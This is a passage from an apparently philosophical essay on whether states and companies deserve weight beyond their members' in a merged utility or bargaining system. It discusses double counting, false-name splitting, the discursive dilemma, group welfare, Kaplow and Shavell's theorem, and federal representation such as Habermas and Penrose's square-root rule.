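Suppose their disagreement is milder, with 75 and 25 per cent instead of 90 and 10, and the cake looks green. With equal starting weights, Alice's priority is 0.25 and Bob's is 0.75. Giving Bob the whole cake scores 0.75 × 30 = 22.5 and splitting it scores 20, so Bob gets it all. If Alice's one-woman company joins as a third party with the same weight, aims and beliefs as Alice, her side's priority rises to 0.5. Splitting the cake then scores (0.5 + 0.75) × 20 = 25, which beats 22.5. Alice still gets the whole cake when it looks red, but she now gets half when she loses the bet.

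With Critch's original 90 per cent, doubling Alice's weight would change neither decision, because the evidence favours one side too strongly. Doubling a weight matters less as the evidence becomes more lopsided. A system that puts one party ahead by 2,000 to 1 will mostly act like one that puts it ahead by 1,000 to 1. But on questions where the parties' forecasts are about equally good, nothing the system learns will correct the duplication.

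### Does bargaining only measure control of resources?

One could object that none of this is double counting. In a negotiation, a party's influence comes from the assets it controls, so if each asset has only one controller, it strengthens only one party. Ana's savings add to her influence and her state's tanks add to the state's, even if the state then uses that influence to benefit her.

Two parties can often count the same asset in their disagreement points, meaning what each would have without a merger. Suppose a population has savings of 60 and a state could tax away half of them. The citizens may say that they would have 60 without a merger, and the state may say that it would have 30. Each claim is reasonable by itself, but together they come to 90 when only 60 exists. If the state would really collect the tax, each side's disagreement payoff is 30. Otherwise, the citizens' is 60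 and the state's is 0.

Companies and their owners can produce the same error. Suppose Dora has capital of 30, and Emil is the sole owner of a company that also has capital of 30. A merger would raise the total to 100. If negotiators count Emil's capital once and give him one seat, the remaining 40 is split equally, and he and Dora get 50 each. If they instead credit 30 to the company for its capital and another 30 to Emil for his shares, the credits add up to 90 with Dora's 30, leaving only 10 to split among three seats. Emil and his company then get 66.7 between them, and Dora gets 33.3.

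Nash's definition rules out counting the same capital twice, because the disagreement point, which is what the parties get if they make no deal, must be possible for all of them at once. If two people have 30 each, their fallbacks cannot add up to 90. Real negotiators may not check this, however. Critch warned that a party has a reason to exaggerate how well it would do without a deal, so that the other side offers more. Emil and his company could count the same capital twice without exaggerating, since each could truthfully include it in a description of its own fallback.

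Careful accounting would not be enough either. Suppose the negotiators credit the capital only to the company but let both Emil and the company keep their seats. There is now 40 to share, and Emil and the company together get two thirds. Emil ends up with 56.7 and Dora with 43.3. Every asset has one controller, as the objection requires, but Emil still gains 6.7 from having an organisation with its own seat.

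A bargain can take account of a group's power without giving the group a seat. In Ray and Vohra's *Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats* (2024), the solution maximises the product of the individual gains, but a coalition's members must together receive at least what they could get by walking away. If Emil and Finn could get 0.7 of the unit by leaving together, they would receive 0.35 each and Dora 0.3. If they could get only 0.5, the minimum would make no difference, because they already receive 2/3 between them as individuals. With an extra seat for their group, they would together get 3/4 even if they could do nothing together that they couldn't do apart.

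The resource argument can therefore justify giving a state's citizens more weight when the state controls something they could not use separately. It does not justify adding a seat for the state if the same resources already count towards its citizens' weight.

### The incentive to split into more parties

If seats bring influence, a party will want more of them. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues, 2014) studies players who divide their votes among several identities. In these games, each player has a number of votes, and a coalition wins if its votes reach a quota. One common measure of a player's power, the Shapley–Shubik index, is the probability that she turns a losing coalition into a winning one when players join in random order.

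In the simplest examples, three players have two votes each. One player splits into two identities with one vote each, and the effect on her combined power depends on the quota.

| Votes needed, out of 6 | Power before the split | Power after the split |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

When a decision needs all six votes, every identity has a veto, so the player who splits into two identities holds two of the four vetoes. When a decision needs five votes, the other two players need only one of her identities to win, so she loses half her power.

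Aziz and colleagues proved that in a game with n players, splitting into two identities can multiply a player's Shapley–Shubik power by at most 2n/(n + 1), and that a player can reach this limit when everyone must agree. The Nash product gives the same factor, because a person with two of n + 1 seats gets 2/(n + 1) of the unit instead of 1/n. She gains more with more identities. If Dora bargained with Emil and Finn through ten identities, she would hold ten of the twelve seats and get 5/6 of the unit.

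The possibility of losing power somewhat deters players from splitting in ordinary voting. Deciding whether a player has any split that would increase its power is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. *False-Name Manipulation in Weighted Voting Games is Hard for Probabilistic Polynomial Time* (Rey and Rothe, 2013) shows that the problem is even harder for the Shapley–Shubik index. But these results describe the worst cases across all possible quotas, and Aziz and colleagues found that the calculation is manageable when the numbers of votes are not too large. When a merger needs every party's consent, splitting always increases a player's power, so no calculation is needed.

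A company can legally and cheaply get a second seat by registering a subsidiary, while a person would have to invent somebody. A company that buys another also has a reason to keep it separate. If three equal parties must all agree and one absorbs another, its share rises from 1/3 to 1/2. If it keeps its purchase as a separate party and controls both seats, its share rises to 2/3. The other parties could refuse to negotiate with an obvious shell company, but they would need a rule for distinguishing it from a company with aims of its own.

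## Whether states and companies have interests beyond their members'

A shell company wants whatever its owner wants, so giving it a seat gives the owner a second one. An organisation with aims of its own might have a better claim. To find out how much of a collective's weight is duplicated, we can split its utility function into two parts:

U_g = (s₁U₁ + s₂U₂ + … + sₙUₙ) + R_g.

The sum in brackets is the members' part, which only repeats what the members want. R_g is the residual part, which covers all the collective's aims that we cannot derive from its members' wants. We assumed that R_g was zero in the total-weight formula.

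Suppose a company's utility depends 60 per cent on the average utility of its two owners and 40 per cent on its market share. If the company has a weight of 5 in the merged system, 3 of that goes to the owners, or 1.5 each, and 2 goes to market share. The owners are double counted, because each one's 1.5 is added to the direct weight they already have. The weight on market share doesn't double count anyone, but it needs its own justification, because it would make the merged system pursue the company's market share even when no person gained from it.

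Under the assumptions of Harsanyi's theorem, a collective has a residual part, meaning interests beyond its members', exactly when it prefers one lottery to another even though every member likes the second at least as much. For example, a government has a residual part if it would rather build a monument than a park when every citizen likes the park at least as much.

### The discursive dilemma

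A group can reach conclusions that most of its members reject, even if every member is reasonable. *Eliminating Group Agency* (Moen 2021) illustrates this with a committee of three deciding whether a junior academic gets tenure. The members agree that she should get it if and only if she is both a good researcher and a good teacher.

| | Good researcher? | Good teacher? | Tenure? |
|---|---|---|---|
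| Member A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member B | Yes | No | No |
| Member C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member's answers are consistent, but the majority's are not. This is the discursive dilemma. List and Pettit proved that the problem is general. When propositions are logically linked, no method of combining judgements can meet all four of these conditions:

- It accepts any consistent set of judgements from each member.
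- It always gives the group a complete and consistent set of judgements.
- It gives every member's judgements the same weight.
- It settles each proposition only by what the members think of that proposition, and in the same way for all propositions.

A group therefore has to give up at least one of these conditions. It could require a supermajority, which for three propositions has to be more than two thirds. In a committee of three, that means unanimity, and this committee would reach no verdict because each question has a dissenter. Giving some members more say would waste what the others know, and List and Pettit also consider it undemocratic. They prefer to drop the last condition. Under a premise-based procedure, the committee votes on research and teaching and derives the conclusion, so the academic gets tenure although two members oppose it. If the committee instead uses a conclusion-based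 procedure, it votes only on tenure and refuses it.

List and Pettit's case for group agents starts from the fact that the same three people with the same opinions grant tenure under one procedure and refuse it under another. We therefore cannot work out the group's view from the members' views on tenure alone. List and Pettit conclude that we explain and predict such groups better by treating them as agents with their own beliefs and aims. Their view requires nothing mysterious, because they define a belief by its function. Any state of an organisation that represents the world and guides what the organisation does is a belief, whatever it consists of. In *Three kinds of collective attitudes*, List compares this to how many philosophers think about minds and brains. The members' attitudes and actions together determine what the group thinks, as neurons determine what a person thinks, but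 there is no simple way to translate one into the other.

A group's decisions can go against the preferences of every member. Moen's *Redundant Group Agency* describes a procedure in which different subgroups have the final say on different premises. Suppose a museum's curators decide whether entry is free, and its finance staff decide how to pay for it. The curators want free entry, but would rather charge visitors than sell any paintings. The finance staff want to charge visitors, but think a free museum should sell paintings to balance its books. The museum ends up free and selling its paintings, although everyone would have preferred to charge visitors and keep the collection.

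By the test above, the museum has a residual part. But I don't think anyone would argue that selling paintings is in the museum's interest and so deserves some weight in a merger. The museum has this policy only because of how it divides its decisions.

The tenure committee doesn't even have a residual part. All three members want to give tenure to people who are good at both research and teaching, and they disagree only about the facts. If the committee joined a merger, it would have the same utility function as its members and would add only its own beliefs, which a system following Critch's rule would track separately. The discursive dilemma is therefore good evidence that groups can make their own judgements, but much weaker evidence that they have their own interests.

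### What people mean by "the country wants"

List distinguishes three kinds of collective attitude. An aggregate attitude summarises what individuals think, as an opinion poll does. It depends on the rule used to summarise, and the individuals need not see themselves as a group. An attitude is common when every member holds it, believes every other member holds it, believes every other member believes this too, and so on. Money works because people have a common belief that others will accept it. A corporate attitude belongs to the collective as an agent and guides its actions.

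A separate weight for a state or company can add something to a merged system only if it represents a corporate attitude, meaning one that belongs to the group itself and isn't just a summary of its members' attitudes. For example, a state may act, through its intelligence services, on questions that most of its citizens have never thought about. If a negotiator says that her country wants something and means that most or all of its citizens want it, a weight for the country counts those citizens twice. She has an argument for a separate weight only if she means a corporate aim, and then she has to admit that the citizens may not share it.

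List also describes false common attitudes, where people privately reject something but believe that everyone else supports it. A US survey suggested that in 1968 most white adults greatly overestimated how many other whites supported racial segregation. A government that based its aims on such a belief would appear to pursue a national purpose beyond individual wishes, but that purpose would rest on a mistake about those wishes.

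### Moen's case against group agents

Moen thinks that people who describe groups as agents overlook how members behave inside them. List and Pettit's argument depends on members voting sincerely, and members often have a reason not to. Suppose the tenure committee uses the premise-based procedure, and B and C care mainly about refusing tenure. B thinks the academic is a good researcher but votes that she isn't. C thinks she is a good teacher but votes that she isn't. The majority now rejects both premises and the conclusion, so the committee's judgments are consistent without any correction.

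B and C might instead care mainly about getting the judgements on research and teaching right. If so, they vote sincerely under the premise-based procedure. Under the conclusion-based procedure, they vote for tenure against their own opinion so that the committee can accept both premises. In each case, the result depends on what B and C care about, not on the procedure.

| What B and C care about most | Premise-based procedure | Conclusion-based procedure |
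|---|---|---|
| Whether the academic gets tenure | Refused | Refused |
| The judgements on research and teaching | Granted | Granted |

Moen concludes that the members control the group's attitudes, so the explanation doesn't need a group agent. List and Pettit know that members may vote strategically, and discuss two remedies. A group could use a procedure in which members never gain by lying, but such procedures have to treat the propositions as independent, and the dilemma arises because they are linked. The group could also persuade its members to care more about the reasons for a decision than about the decision itself. Moen replies that the second remedy makes group agency an ideal, when List and Pettit meant it to explain how real people behave.

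If Moen is right, much of what looks like a residual part is the members' part after tactical voting. Giving the tenure committee a weight would then mostly strengthen B and C, who get their way.

Moen's argument still allows a group's official position to differ from what its members believe. In one of his examples, a political party with three members has to decide whether greenhouse gas emissions cause global warming and whether to support policies to reduce them. All three believe that emissions cause warming, but two oppose the policies and vote against the scientific claim to avoid committing the party to them. The party then officially denies something that every member believes. Moen can explain this without a group agent, but a merger that took parties' statements at face value would still include the official position.

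His examples also involve small groups whose members know how the others will vote, which is a reasonable assumption for a committee but not for the citizens of a large state. Rules, contracts and budgets can keep an organisation pursuing an aim after the people who chose that aim have left. I therefore think some corporate aims are real, but we should check whether a few members are behind an aim before we attribute it to the group.

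### Having aims without having welfare

An organisation's aims would support a claim to weight if achieving them were good for the organisation itself. Being an agent isn't enough to make that true. List's definition of an agent doesn't require experiences, and he says it leaves open an agent's moral standing. A thermostat is arguably a trivial agent with a goal about the temperature, but few people would say that reaching that temperature is good for the thermostat.

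If welfare requires experience, a group can have welfare only if it is conscious. Moen notes that List and Pettit have both described group agents as conscious, because a group has to be aware of its own attitudes to keep them consistent. This seems to mean that the group can monitor its attitudes, as a company with good auditors can, which is different from having experiences. According to Leffler's *Zombies Incorporated*, List thinks a sufficiently complex group could in principle have experiences, but denies that any existing group does.

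Leffler accepts that companies can do many things that agents do, but argues that they only mimic agents like us, because they cannot experience anything. Much of the argument rests on intuitions about cases. In one, a president has to settle a wage dispute. A 5 per cent rise would satisfy the workers' desires exactly as much as refusing it would satisfy the companies' desire to invest, and the choice has no other important effects. Leffler thinks the workers' desires obviously matter more. In another, a coal company pollutes more than its share and spreads misinformation about the climate. Closing the company seems acceptable, but killing a person who had done the same damage would be monstrous.

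Leffler distinguishes being "respectable" from being "notable". Someone respectable limits what others may do to pursue their own interests. Something notable deserves attention, but the interests of others determine how it should be treated. Leffler thinks companies are at most notable. In a merger, a company's residual part would then get weight only when this serves people.

The wage case comes close to assuming that companies have no welfare, so it won't persuade anyone who believes they do. But it isolates the right question, which is whether a company's interests matter apart from their effects on people. In ordinary disputes, company investment matters because it eventually leads to wages, products and pensions. Once we take those effects away, as Leffler does, I find it very hard to see what the company could still be owed.

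Some philosophers give companies a higher status. Leffler discusses Silver's (2019) argument that companies have, or may have, many of the properties that philosophers use to explain why people matter, including goals, intellectual abilities and complex psychologies. Silver adds that we may be bad at judging whether companies are conscious because they are so unlike us, and thinks the moral stakes are high enough to keep the possibility open. Leffler answers that the stakes are high in both directions, because treating companies as we treat people could greatly harm people and animals.

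Silver also suggests that a business corporation may value different things from a person, such as the security of its assets and its ability to return profits to shareholders. If so, even a conscious company would add less to a merger than one might expect, because its shareholders already want those profits and have their own weights. To add more, the company would also need to want something else that is good for it.

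### Group well-being and the members' well-being

*What Is Group Well-Being?* (Wiland, 2022) describes four views of how a group's well-being relates to that of its members. On the reductive view, it is a mathematical function of the members' well-being, such as the average. On the independent view, it depends entirely on other things. Wiland finds this plausible for a profit-making company, which might do well just by gaining market share. On the partial view, it depends on both the members' well-being and other things. On the eliminativist view, groups have no well-being, and Wiland thinks this may be right for a crowd waiting outside a shop.

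On the reductive view, a group has no interests beyond its members', while on the partial and independent views it has some. Wiland doesn't choose among the three views, and suspects that different ones are right for different groups.

Members' interests might also depend on their group's, so that people do better simply because their group does. Wiland imagines two runners on different teams who finish in the same time, each sixth on their own team. Only a team's first five runners count towards its result. Both runners hope that Arkansas wins and are equally pleased when it does, but only one of them runs for Arkansas. Wiland finds it plausible that the Arkansas runner benefits in a way the other does not, although their individual achievements and attitudes are the same.

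If this is right, a utility function that represents only the Arkansas runner's preferences leaves out something that is good for her. Because that good is still hers, the merged system could correct her utility function and would not need to give the team a weight as well.

Wiland considers a case in which a group's well-being and a member's depend on each other. A philosopher makes a discovery, which is good for her, and so for her department, and so for her again. Wiland uses made-up numbers to show that this loop need not make both infinitely well off. Her well-being starts at 50 and her department's at 500, and a tenth of each depends on the other. The discovery raises her well-being to 60, a gain of 20 per cent. The department's well-being then rises by 2 per cent, to 510. This raises hers by another 0.2 per cent, to about 60.1, and the later gains are tiny.

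The calculation is similar for companies that own parts of each other, where each round adds less than the one before but the books still overstate the assets. If the philosopher and her department each had a weight of 1 in a merged system, a discovery worth 10 to her would add a little over 20 to the total. Wiland only needs to show that the benefits don't grow without limit, and he does, but that doesn't make it right to add them up.

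### Lovett and Riedener on what we owe to organisations

In *Group agents and moral status*, Lovett and Riedener imagine Goldman Sachs writing to an electoral commissioner to demand the vote. The bank argues that women won the vote in 1920 and the Voting Rights Act followed in the 1960s, yet companies, colleges and clubs still have no say in the laws they live under. The demand seems misguided. It would also have been odd for Standard Oil's lawyer to tell a judge that the state must not break up the company because the company had a right to life.

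Other claims by organisations seem reasonable. If you sign a contract with the University of Oxford to set up a graduate programme and then do nothing, you seem to wrong the university. If an orphanage gave you a happy childhood and now needs money, you seem to owe it gratitude. Lovett and Riedener accept that organisations are group agents, and ask why we seem to owe them some of the things we owe people but not others.

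They first consider an individualistic answer, that whatever we seem to owe an organisation we really owe to one or more of its members. They find three problems with it:

- Members leave. If everyone who looked after you has left the orphanage, you still seem to owe something to the orphanage, although the individualistic answer directs all your gratitude to the former staff.
- Members may never have acquired a claim. The staff may only have been doing their jobs, which Lovett and Riedener think creates no debt of gratitude, and the person who accepted your promise may have accepted it on the university's behalf.
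- Paying the members doesn't settle the debt. You could buy the orphanage's staff flowers or stock the Oxford dons' wine collections, and still seem to owe the institution something.

A purely collectivistic account bases an organisation's moral claims on features of the organisation alone. If being a rational agent were enough for moral claims, organisations would have claims to promises and gratitude, but Goldman Sachs would also have a claim to the vote. If all claims came from welfare, organisations would have every kind of claim or none, depending on whether they have welfare. A combined view would hold that agency supports claims to promises and gratitude, while only welfare supports the rights to life and the vote. Lovett and Riedener call this ad hoc, because denying someone the vote restricts her agency at least as much as ingratitude does, so agency should also support a right to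 vote.

Lovett and Riedener's own answer is the Group Interest View, which holds that people have an interest in doing things well together, and in particular in taking part in a successful group agent. They think taking part is valuable because organisations can do things that no individual can, such as care for thousands of orphans over a century. Participation is good for someone only if she takes part willingly, so a cook forced to work in a restaurant's kitchen gains nothing from the restaurant's success. If you break a promise to Oxford, you make it harder for the university to act, which damages its current members' interest in its success. Compensating the university is usually the best way to repair the damage. On this view, we owe organisations themselves nothing, but we often have to act as if we did because of what we owe their members.

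On this view, Goldman Sachs has no claim to the vote because it has no welfare, so the vote cannot be good for it. One of its executives might benefit if the bank had a vote, but everyone else has a strong interest in her not getting an extra vote through the bank. Lovett and Riedener argue that if all group agents could vote, policy would shift even further towards what those groups want.

If the interest in an organisation's success belongs to people, a merged system that gives those people direct weight already counts it. Suppose a thousand employees of a bank each value its success at 0.01 and each have a direct weight of 1. The system then counts the bank's success at 10 before the bank gets any weight. Giving the bank weight because its success matters to its employees would count the same interest again.

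Duplicating everyone's votes equally would be harmless here too, but in practice the extra votes would give more power to the people with the largest stakes in organisations. They would also add any residual interests of the organisations that no voter shares. Lovett and Riedener don't try to measure the size of the effect.

Lovett and Riedener apply the same view to states. Citizens of a democracy take part in what their state does by voting, petitioning and protesting, so its success can be good for them in this special way. Subjects of an autocracy mostly don't take part, or do so under threat. Its officials do take part, but Lovett and Riedener regard their interest in the state's success as illegitimate because the state violates other people's right to govern themselves. A dictator would therefore have a particularly weak case for giving his state a weight on the grounds that it is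 a great collective achievement.

The view depends on the assumption that organisations lack welfare because they lack experiences. Someone who thinks that welfare is just the satisfaction of desires could reply that Goldman Sachs has desires, and so has welfare. The view also relies on a contested theory that derives claims from interests, although Lovett and Riedener think that a version based on people's autonomy would lead to similar conclusions. Even so, it seems to me the best of the three accounts, because it explains why organisations seem to matter without counting them as additional beneficiaries.

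### The price of weighting the residual

Suppose a merged system has to choose between closing a company (S) and keeping it going (T). Ten people, including the company's owners, each value S at 1 and T at 0.9, because they could use the company's staff and computers slightly better elsewhere. The company aims only to survive, so it values S at 0 and T at 1. Each person has a weight of 1, and the company has a weight of 5.

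| | S | T |
|---|---|---|
| Ten people | 10 | 9 |
| Company | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 10 | 14 |

T wins by 14 to 10, although every person prefers S. The company has a weight of 5, but any weight above 1, which is one person's weight, would be enough. This is because the ten people together lose only 1 from T.

In 2001, the economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell proved that any method of ranking options that gives independent weight to something other than people's utilities will sometimes choose an option that everybody likes less than another. This applies even if the system gives only a small weight to a state's or company's separate interests. For example, every person might be indifferent between two options, while the system ranks one higher because of those interests. If the other option is then made slightly better for everyone, for instance by giving each person a little more of some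 good that they all want, everyone will prefer it. But if the improvement is small enough, the system will still choose the option it ranked higher before.

In the example with ten people, a company with a weight of 5 could override improvements worth up to 0.5 to each person, and one with a weight of 0.01 could override improvements worth up to 0.001. A lower weight makes the conflict rarer and less harmful but doesn't remove it.

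The proof's two main assumptions are that there is some good that everyone wants more of, and that the system's ranking changes gradually, so a tiny improvement cannot outweigh a definite advantage elsewhere. The proof doesn't rely on expected utility, so critics who reject that part of Harsanyi's theorem still have to answer it.

One possible solution is to give up the gradual ranking and use the residual part only to break ties, so that the company would decide between two options only when every person was indifferent. This would never override a unanimous preference, but exact ties among many people are so rare that the company would have almost no influence.

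The system could also remove any option that everyone likes less than another available one, and then add up the weights as before. In the example, this removes T and leaves S. But if one of the ten people changed her mind and valued S at 0.9 and T at 1, T would stay on the list and win by 14.1 to 9.9, even though the other nine prefer S.

A third reply is that unanimous preferences don't always deserve respect. All ten people might prefer S because of the same factual mistake, or they might agree on it for incompatible reasons. This is a fair criticism of the Pareto principle but a poor reason to give the company a weight. When people seem mistaken, the system should work out what they would want if they were better informed, and the company's wish to survive doesn't help determine that.

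Others accept the conflict because they think some things matter even when nobody would benefit from them. Kaplow and Shavell were writing about fairness, and many people would accept a small loss for everyone to avoid punishing an innocent person. They might say the same about preserving a species. That is much harder to say about a company's market share or a ministry's wish to keep its budget.

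The most serious reply is that the company is also an individual. If it belongs on the list of individuals, the preference for S is not unanimous, because one of the eleven parties prefers T, and the theorem is no objection to choosing T. Neither this theorem nor Harsanyi's determines who belongs on the list. Whether the theorem counts against a company's residual part therefore depends on the earlier question of whether anything can be good or bad for a company in itself. The evidence that companies have welfare is weak, so I think the ten people's unanimous preference should win.

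The theorem still allows facts about states and companies to influence people's weights. A merger might give a state's citizens more weight for reasons that don't assume the state has interests. The total would still depend only on people's utilities, and the system would never choose one option when everyone preferred another.

### What would survive extrapolation

If a merged system uses people's extrapolated preferences, it presumably has to extrapolate the aims of collectives too. Much of the part that goes beyond their members' aims would probably then disappear. With full information, the tenure committee's members would agree about the academic's research and teaching, and the committee's verdict would match theirs. The museum's curators and finance staff would see where their separate decisions were leading and would charge visitors instead. A government would find out that its citizens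 had never really supported a policy that each thought the others supported.

One way to extrapolate what a state or company wants is to work out what each member would want if they knew more, then run the organisation's usual decision procedure on those preferences. The result would still depend partly on the procedure, but no longer on members' mistakes. Another way is to keep the organisation's official purpose fixed and ask how it would pursue that purpose if it knew more. An oil company would then get better at selling oil, even if all its owners would want it to stop once they knew more.

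The second method preserves more of the residual part, but only by exempting the company's purpose from the reflection that people's aims must go through. I see no good reason for this exemption. Ana may come to think that some of her aims were mistaken, and extrapolation is supposed to account for that. A company's owners can usually change its purpose too, so a faithful extrapolation should include the changes they would make.

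Some purposes would survive because nobody has the power to change them. A founder might leave money to a foundation on the condition that it maintains her family's tomb forever. Even if the trustees learned everything about the tomb and stopped caring about it, the foundation would still have to maintain it. But this purpose began as the founder's wish, so if it deserves any weight, it most naturally belongs in her own utility function, provided that the merged system counts the dead.

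## Reasons for counting people again through their state or company

Even if states and companies have no welfare of their own and only people matter in the end, there might be a reason to represent Ana, the nurse with the pension fund, a second time through her state. Her direct weight might fail to express something she cares about, or she might need protection that no weight can give her. But anyone who argues this way has to explain why she needs a second channel rather than a larger or more accurate direct weight.

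### Citizens of a union and of its member states

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas defended double representation in his work on the European Union. Smaller EU states have more seats in the European Parliament per inhabitant than larger ones, which is called degressive proportionality. Malta has six seats for about half a million people and Germany has 96 for more than 80 million, so a German member represents roughly nine times as many people as a Maltese one. This seems to treat citizens unequally. In *Citizen and State Equality in a Supranational Political Community*, Habermas (2017) argued that this apparent conflict with equality disappears once we see who founded the Union.

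Habermas argues that the European Union was founded by a *pouvoir constituant mixte*, a mixed form of the authority to make a constitution (constituent power). In his view, the citizens of Europe as a whole share this power with the peoples of the member states, and the same individuals belong to both. Ana wants an effective European democracy as a citizen of the Union, but as a citizen of her state she also wants to keep the institutions through which she and her compatriots already govern themselves. Extra seats for small states can then reflect what she wants in both roles.

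Eriksen, in a review of Habermas's *The Crisis of the European Union*, stresses that the individual citizen remains the only source of the Union's legitimacy, so the argument doesn't treat states as additional beneficiaries. Habermas also applied the idea to the whole world. In the interview *Discourse Theory and International Law* (von Bogdandy and Habermas, 2013), he proposed that states and all the world's citizens should jointly found a global order, which would leave states in a comparatively strong position.

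James Madison made a similar case for the United States Constitution in 1788. In Federalist 39, he described the planned government as partly national and partly federal. The House of Representatives would draw its power from the American people, and the Senate from the states as equal political societies. Federalist 62, which historians usually attribute to him, defends the states' equal votes in the Senate as a way to recognise and preserve the sovereignty they had kept. It also admits that equal votes came from a compromise, not a theory. The compromise explains why large states accepted the Senate, but it doesn't show that a citizen of a small state deserves more weight than a citizen of a large one.

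The best reply to Habermas is that one utility function can contain both of Ana's interests, even though a person with two roles may need two ballots because each ballot records a single choice. Suppose Ana values a European climate law at 5 and her parliament's control of energy policy at 3, and the law would end that control. Her utility function gives the law a net value of 2. If the merged system also gives weight to her state, and this counts the loss of control a second time, the total becomes −1. The system would then reject a law that Ana wants even when she considers both of her roles.

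This reply leaves out part of what self-government means. Ana may want her own parliament to decide about energy even when the Union would decide better. A weight cannot guarantee that her parliament decides, because other weights can always exceed it. Patberg (2026) describes Habermas's model as a deliberate safeguard, in which the national peoples take part only on condition that their constitutions survive. This condition limits what the Union may do, whereas Malta's six seats do not, since the rest of the Parliament can easily outvote them.

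Critics also doubt that the extra seats represent national interests. *The European Parliament as a Forum of National Interest?* (2017) argues that the Parliament is legally designed for political alliances across borders, so Habermas's explanation doesn't fit the institution. Habermas had also suggested a European counterpart to the US Senate, with equal standing for every state. According to openDemocracy's *Jürgen Habermas, our European Hegel*, the historian Jonathan Israel and others asked him who would send the members, and what would happen to peoples without a state. Those peoples would be represented once and everybody else twice, like the stateless person whose total weight is 1 when her neighbours have 2.

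The safeguard also makes sense only if there is a national democracy worth protecting. Patberg points out that democracy has regressed in some member states, which has long raised the question of whether the Union should help to restore it. If a government no longer lets its citizens govern themselves, Habermas's reason for representing them through it no longer applies, even though the state may still demand to be given weight.

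### Peoples or persons

The American philosopher John Rawls gave whole peoples an even larger role. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he imagined representatives who agree on fair rules for international relations without knowing how large or powerful their own people is. Each people has one representative, whatever its population. Rawls thought the representatives would agree to treat peoples as equals, stay out of each other's affairs and help societies too burdened to maintain decent institutions, but not to keep redistributing wealth between countries once those societies had such institutions.

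One reason for starting with peoples is that, as Eriksen summarises Rawls, norms of justice arise among those who live under the same coercive state. Another is that each people is responsible for its own choices. Rawls described two countries that start out equally rich. One industrialises and saves, while the other prefers a more leisurely life, and some decades later the first is twice as rich. He thought taxing the first country to benefit the second would be unacceptable, because each had chosen its own path.

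Charles Beitz and Thomas Pogge, who wanted to apply Rawls's earlier theory of domestic justice to the whole world, hold that the basic units should be persons. Beitz argued that trade, investment and international institutions already bind people into a global system with large effects on their lives, so justice applies across borders. For Pogge, individual human beings are the ultimate units of moral concern, and states matter only because of them. Rawls's own example shows why this is plausible. The leisurely country's decision leaves some people poorer who didn't choose it, such as children born later and citizens who voted for industry.

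In the ten-person example, equal representation for peoples would give each of state A's four citizens 12.5 per cent of the weight and each of state B's six citizens 8.3 per cent. Equal representation for persons would give everyone 10 per cent. Neither side of this debate counts anybody twice, because Rawls represents people only through their peoples and the cosmopolitans represent them only as individuals. So even a negotiator who agrees with Rawls can't rely on him to justify adding a people's weight to its members' own weights.

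### Penrose's square-root rule

A more mathematical argument starts from the goal of giving everyone equal influence. Suppose the citizens of each state vote, and a delegate then casts the state's votes in a council the way the majority chose. Lionel Penrose calculated in 1946 how much power each state needs for every citizen, whichever state they live in, to have the same chance of affecting the result.

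A citizen decides her state's vote only if the other voters are evenly split. With three voters who decide independently, as if by tossing coins, the other two split in 2 of 4 equally likely cases, so her chance is 1/2. With five voters, the other four split evenly in 6 of 16 cases, so her chance is 3/8. For a large number of voters n, the chance is approximately

√(2/(πn)).

A voter's chance of deciding her state's vote is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the state's population. Her chance of deciding the council's vote is that chance multiplied by the chance that her state's vote is decisive in the council. If the state's power in the council is proportional to √n, the √n cancels and her chance doesn't depend on her state's size. A state of nine million people should then have three times the power of a state of one million.

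A state's power in this sense differs from its number of votes. If three states have 5, 5 and 1 votes and a decision needs 6, any two of them can pass it, so all three have equal power. *From a toy model to the double square root voting system* therefore treats the choice of quota as part of the problem, and reports that experts have mostly proposed quotas between 60 and 74 per cent for square-root systems.

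The result depends heavily on the assumption that citizens vote independently, but citizens of one state often share news media, party loyalties and economic interests. Suppose that on each question every citizen of a state has the same probability of voting yes, and that this probability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Then every possible number of yes votes among the other n − 1 citizens, from 0 to n − 1, is equally likely. A citizen decides the vote when the others split evenly, which is one of those n possibilities, so the chance of deciding it is 1/n.

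| Voters in the state | Chance of deciding with independent votes | Chance of deciding with a shared leaning |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 10,001 | 0.80% | 0.01% |

When voters in a state share a leaning, having a hundred times as many voters gives each one a hundredth of the chance of deciding the state's vote, so equal influence would require state power in proportion to population. *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π* (2011) reaches the same result for the extreme case where each state votes unanimously, although its own proposal still uses the square-root rule. In *The fate of the square root law for correlated voting* (2012), Kirsch and Langner modelled voters who influence one another, using mathematics that physicists developed for magnets, and worked out which weights bring the council's vote closest to the public's. *On the democratic weights of nations*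 (2017) finds that fair weights depend on how much people differ within each state compared with how much the states differ from one another.

This makes the square root rule harder to defend. If citizens' votes are as independent as coin tosses, their state has no common view that needs a separate representative. If citizens share interests that set them apart from people in other states, the square root is probably the wrong formula, and a state's weight should be closer to proportional to its population.

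In Penrose's council, the majority in each state takes all of the state's votes. The square-root rule also corrects for this, but a weighted sum of utilities may not need the correction. If a state's utility function is the average of its citizens' utilities, a weight of √n gives each citizen an indirect weight of 1/1,000 in the state with one million people and only 1/3,000 in the state with nine million. Weights in proportion to population would give citizens of both states the same indirect weight.

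Even when states do vote as blocs, Penrose's calculation shows only how to divide power among them if people act through states. It is not a reason to add states to a system that already represents everybody directly. All ten million people in the example would have the same influence in a single direct vote.

### Weight in proportion to stakes

Equal influence may be the wrong goal. Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010) argue in *Democracy and Proportionality* that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stakes in it, meaning how much it affects their interests. People with no stake would therefore have no vote. On this view, equal votes suit a national election, where stakes are roughly equal, but not a decision that barely affects most people and could ruin a few. Brighouse and Fleurbaey mention shareholder votes, which are proportional to shares, as a familiar example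 of unequal weights.

On this view, a shareholder seems to have a good claim to extra weight. A person with her life savings in a firm would lose far more than a stranger if it collapsed, and if everyone had an equal vote, many strangers could together close the firm while losing little themselves.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey support the principle with a theorem. Let Iᵢ(x) measure how well option x serves person i's interests, and let f be a function that gives extra importance to gains for the worse off. In a vote between x and y, person i gets a voting weight of

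|f(Iᵢ(x)) − f(Iᵢ(y))|.

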